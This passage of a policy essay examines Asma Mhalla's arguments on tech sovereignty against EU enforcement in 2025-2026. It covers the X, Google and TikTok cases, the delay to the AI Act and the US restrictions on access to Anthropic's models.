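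## 2025 and 2026: American pressure and the test of European enforcement

Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 with Musk as an adviser, while the European Commission was still investigating Musk's platform, X. Trump soon demanded that Europe drop its digital rules. European regulators had to decide whether to keep fining American companies, which tested Mhalla's doubts about enforcement. She responded to the new administration in *Cyberpunk*, published that September.

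### Europe in *Cyberpunk*

Most of the book is about the United States. Erika Pirić (2025), reviewing it for the Croatian political science journal *Anali*, identifies as one of its main theses that a new technological totalitarianism is taking root in America and, at the margins, in the European Union. C.H. Beck, which publishes the German edition, advertises it with Mhalla's claim that we are sliding into a new regime rather than living through a crisis of democracy.

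Mhalla described the companies and the state in *Technopolitique* as two heads that sometimes disagreed, but in *Cyberpunk* she describes them as nearly fused. The Leipziger Zeitung, a German newspaper, reports that she calls the result a "Dileviathan", in which the state falls apart and re-forms together with the largest companies. According to Sautter and Cadou (2025), in *Cyberpunk et si beau livre*, she also thinks it would be unwise to wait for the two to tear each other apart. That warning has held up well, since Washington's hostility to European digital law did not soften after Trump and Musk fell out in public three months before the book appeared.

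Penguin Random House attributes to the book the bolder claim that Big Tech is a "parallel sovereignty". That claim became less convincing in June 2026, when the American government restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, a leading AI company, and Europeans lost them overnight. A sovereign power would not need Washington's permission to serve its own customers. The episode fits Thibout's view that the companies obey Washington in the end better than it fits Mhalla's.

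Mhalla discusses Europe only briefly. She describes a continent without clear strategic partners or a defined alternative, and sees in this a chance for Europe to rethink its position. Pirić finds the analysis too centred on America. She argues that European and American populists share ideas, but that Europe's institutions and history differ enough to need a different model. This is a serious objection to applying the book to the EU, because one election can change who runs every American federal agency, but no single election could change who runs the Commission, the Court of Justice and 27 national governments.

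Reviewers have also struggled with the style. Tobias Becker, in Mladina's *Možgani na povodcu* (2026), could not decide whether the book was a great hit or complete nonsense. Sautter and Cadou called it irritating but indispensable, and complained that it overuses violent words such as "fascism". Pirić makes the weightier criticism that Mhalla uses "postmodern fascism", "hypermodern fascism" and "neofascism" as if they meant the same thing, and that totalitarianism remains closer to a metaphor than to a defined concept. Boullier had made much the same complaint about her previous book. Without a definition, it is hard to say what evidence would show whether Europe was becoming totalitarian.

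### From industrial policy to resistance

*Cyberpunk* ends with an appeal to Europeans. Mhalla writes that everyone expects them to lose, and that they are consenting to defeat without having thought of fighting back. She recalls the contempt Vice-President JD Vance showed for Europe in his February 2025 speech in Munich. She wants Europeans to respond by defending their basic freedoms: to live without intrusion into their private lives, to think and speak without fear, and to move about and protest without surveillance.

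Her remedies are mostly for citizens. Sautter and Cadou quote a list that includes art, poetry, dance, cafés, assemblies and free universities open to all. She says people should first wean themselves off their screens and slow down. According to Pirić, Mhalla treats journalism, the courts and universities as democracy's first defences. The German edition offers small exercises for free thinkers and recommends Orwell, Camus and Thoreau. The Berlin newspaper taz describes the ending as a call to rebellion. Her talk for TED en Français has a similarly combative title, *Technofascisme : empires contre démocraties*, as listed on Anghami, a music and podcast service.

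This is very different from her earlier plan, which depended on procurement, competition law and 20 to 30 years of industrial policy. Reviewers of *Cyberpunk* describe almost nothing of that kind and hardly mention European law. The Leipziger Zeitung attributes to Mhalla the observation that we did nothing to limit Big Tech's greed. If that is a fair summary, she now contradicts what she told Politique Internationale, that Brussels had set limits on the large platforms.

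The new diagnosis also makes her "mixed" sovereignty harder to defend. She had wanted Europe to work with Big Tech for 20 or 30 years and learn from it. A ministry that followed this advice would now be signing long contracts with companies she regards as half of a totalitarian system. She could still argue that Europe has to buy from them until it has something better, but then the period she proposed looks far too long.

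According to Pirić, Mhalla thinks the new system can absorb any opposition and turn it into a product, which is a further problem for resistance through culture. This applies to poetry, public debate and her own book, whose English edition is on pre-order in Apple's online bookshop for March 2027. Assemblies can usefully change what voters demand from governments, but someone still has to write the contracts and enforce the law.

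### Fines under the threat of tariffs

Thibout returned to the subject in September 2025, in IRIS's *Trump, Brussels and the Digital Giants*, after Trump had called for the repeal of European digital regulation. Trump regards the rules as protectionism against American companies and had threatened tariffs and other trade measures against countries that kept them.

The Commission had already fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025. On 5 September it fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law for abusing its position in online advertising. According to press reports, it had delayed this decision for several days because the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was worried about the effect on tariff talks with Washington.

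The Commission's delay in fining Google comes closer than any of Mhalla's own examples to a case of a European authority hesitating out of weakness. But the delay was short, and the fine was large. Google also supplies cloud services, phone software and search to much of Europe, so it is the kind of company regulators would spare if her theory were right. The Commission apparently hesitated because of the American government's power over trade, rather than a fear of losing Google's services. A European cloud industry would do little to protect car exporters from tariffs.

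Some of the pressure comes from within Europe. *Inside the far-right network targeting Europe's digital rules* (Simpere, 2026) describes a network of far-right think tanks that attack the rules as censorship, far-right members of the European Parliament who have taken up their arguments, and technology companies that hope to benefit. Musk spoke at a campaign rally of the German far-right party AfD in January 2025. A platform owner who dislikes a European law can therefore help the politicians who would repeal it. Mhalla's idea of companies as political actors explains this better than it explains the Google case.

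### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found three breaches:

- X sold its blue check mark, once a sign that Twitter had verified an account, to anyone who paid, which misled users about who was behind an account.
- Its public archive of advertisements left out important information, such as what an advertisement contained and who had paid for it.
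- It put obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted to study its public data.

Musk responded by calling for the abolition of the EU, which he compared to Nazi Germany. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country, along with four members of organisations that combat online hate and disinformation. Simpere describes the entry bans as retaliation. In February 2026 X challenged the fine before the EU's General Court.

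The fine would be the legal maximum, 6% of worldwide turnover, for a company with sales of €2 billion. X no longer publishes full accounts, but Twitter's revenue was about $5.1 billion in 2021, its last full year on the stock market, and has fallen a great deal since. The fine was therefore probably a substantial part of the maximum for X alone. That maximum would be many times higher if the Commission could count Musk's other companies as part of the same business.

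The amount is trivial for Musk personally, at about 0.3% of the $44 billion he paid for Twitter. This supports Mhalla's suspicion that money is a poor way to discipline an owner who wants political influence. The law still has some hold on him, because the decision also ordered X to correct the breaches, and the Commission can add daily penalties if it does not.

The bigger weakness was how long the case took. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and sent its preliminary findings in July 2024, then took another 17 months to decide. Even then, it settled only the easier questions, such as whether X's advertising archive was complete, which a regulator can check fairly objectively. It left open the much harder question of whether X does enough against illegal content and manipulation. In January 2026 the Commission opened a further investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, after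 people used it to make sexual images of real women and children.

None of the three breaches concerned what users may say on X, so the American charge of censorship is weak. Ifri (2026), a French foreign policy institute, advises the EU to explain this and to avoid appearing to enforce the law more harshly against American companies. It wants the EU to hold firm, because any retreat would damage the EU's credibility, while seeking cooperation with Washington on cybersecurity, fraud and the protection of minors.

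### Changing how a platform works

A case against TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, tests Mhalla's complaint that the business model of social networks is itself the problem.

On the day of the X decision, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive. In preliminary findings in February 2026, it said that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, videos that start automatically, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It thought TikTok would have to change the basic design of the service, for instance by switching off endless scrolling over time and introducing effective breaks.

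If a final decision along these lines survives in court, the DSA will affect TikTok's business model much more directly than Mhalla's account suggests. The decision could reduce the amount of attention TikTok has to sell, though TikTok could still sell advertising. Europe would have achieved this without owning a social network, because the Commission's leverage would come from the European market, which Mhalla had treated as a sign of weakness.

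TikTok's case also shows the advantage of remedies over fines. An order to rebuild the product is harder for an owner to absorb than a fine, which the owner can treat as a business or political expense.

### More time for the AI Act

The EU did make concessions on artificial intelligence. Under the original timetable, most duties for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026. The July 2026 amendment moved the date to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

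Much of the demand to delay the AI Act came from within Europe, so the delay was not simply a concession to Washington. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies need to show that they comply. Mhalla had predicted in 2024 that the Act would become heavy and bureaucratic, and the delay partly supports her prediction.

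The amendment did not postpone the rules that matter most for the largest American developers. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Much of the amendment's relief went to European businesses, and the Commission kept its powers over the developers of the most capable models.

### Enforcement, investment or fewer rules

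Not everyone who finds Europe weak blames its lack of industry, as Mhalla does.

One explanation is timid enforcement. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, points to cautious regulators and weak remedies. A 2025 report of the Assemblée nationale found that the DSA and the DMA had not yet fully met their aims, despite the first penalties, and raised concerns about the direction X had taken under Musk. On this view, the EU already has the powers it needs and should use them faster. The Commission took two years to rule on X's check mark and advertising archive, which is good evidence for this view. Mhalla could answer that regulators are timid because Europe is dependent, but the Google case suggests a narrower cause, fear of tariffs, and slow procedure probably explains much of the rest.

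Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, wants both rules and investment. In the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung interview *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform models*, she calls for an industrial policy that builds on Europe's democratic strengths. She favours open-source software and AI designed for particular sectors.

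Like Mhalla in 2021, Geese wants public money to go to a few strategic fields, but they differ on what Europe should build. Mhalla wanted large European groups, but these could end up with the same power over citizens as the American ones. Geese's approach deals with that danger more directly. It may also be cheaper, because Europe can build good AI systems for hospitals or factories without matching American spending on general models. The risk is that these systems would still run on American chips and cloud services.

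Other critics think the rules themselves hold Europeans back. *Trump is our great opportunity*, an interview in the Catalan newspaper Ara, argues that Europe should deregulate its own technology companies instead of regulating the American ones. It cites OG, an alternative app for Instagram that reached the top of the app stores within days. Meta complained to Apple and Google, and both removed it that night. If European law clearly allowed reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works and how to change it), local companies could rebuild such apps and the American companies could not stop them.

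This proposal is more specific than ordinary deregulation. European copyright law restricts the breaking of digital locks, and these restrictions often protect the dominant companies. Removing some of them would cost little and require no new subsidies. But users would still need a way to install the apps, and Apple and Google control the usual ways to do so. The Digital Markets Act already forces them to open their phones to other app stores, so the proposal would work best alongside this kind of regulation, even though it is meant to replace it.

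The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, objects to the whole turn towards self-sufficiency. *Europe Can't Decouple Its Way to Power* accepts that Europe must plan for volatile American politics but treats "tech sovereignty" as part of a retreat from trade. This is a strong objection to replacing all American technology. It is weaker against Mhalla's 2021 plan, which assumed decades of cooperation, though it might apply to the mood of *Cyberpunk*.

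The EU responded in 2026 with a technology sovereignty package that deals mainly with chips, cloud computing and AI. Zach Meyers argued in the title of a July 2026 article for Encompass, a European affairs magazine, that it was "about reducing risk, not building strength". A government reduces risk when it moves sensitive data to a safer supplier, as France is doing with the Health Data Hub. If Meyers is right, the package meets Mhalla's demand to protect strategic assets but leaves undone the harder part of her plan, an industrial policy to build companies that others depend on.

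### Selective and mixed sovereignty

The American restrictions of June 2026 led Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", to argue for industrial capacity. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, Bradford (2026) wrote that many European companies had already begun to rely on Anthropic's models when they lost access to them. Washington later restored access, but she concluded that the United States was no longer a reliable ally. She considers total technological sovereignty an illusion but also rejects resignation to being America's vassal, and she argues that Europe should look for a third way in AI.

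Strikingly, the scholar best known for describing Europe's regulatory power now emphasizes supply so heavily. No fine or audit under the DSA or the AI Act could have restored European companies' access to their models. Those laws regulate a supplier's conduct in the European market, but they are of very little use when another government orders the supplier to leave it. The episode is the strongest evidence so far for Mhalla's argument that rules without technology give Europe only defensive sovereignty.

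Bradford's "selective" sovereignty resembles Mhalla's "mixed" version. Both writers accept some dependence and want Europe to concentrate on what matters most. But Mhalla began with what Europe could learn from American companies, and she imagined a European government with the courage to end a partnership when necessary. Bradford starts from a case in which the American government ended the partnership without warning.

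European governments can take years to leave a supplier by choice, as France did with Microsoft, but they need a working substitute already in place if the supplier could disappear overnight. The disconnected cloud that Mhalla discussed in 2024 might preserve data and installed software, but it would not provide access to a model that runs only on its developer's servers. For AI, a model that Europeans can download and run on their own machines is a safer backup, even if it is less capable, because they would still have their copies after an export ban.
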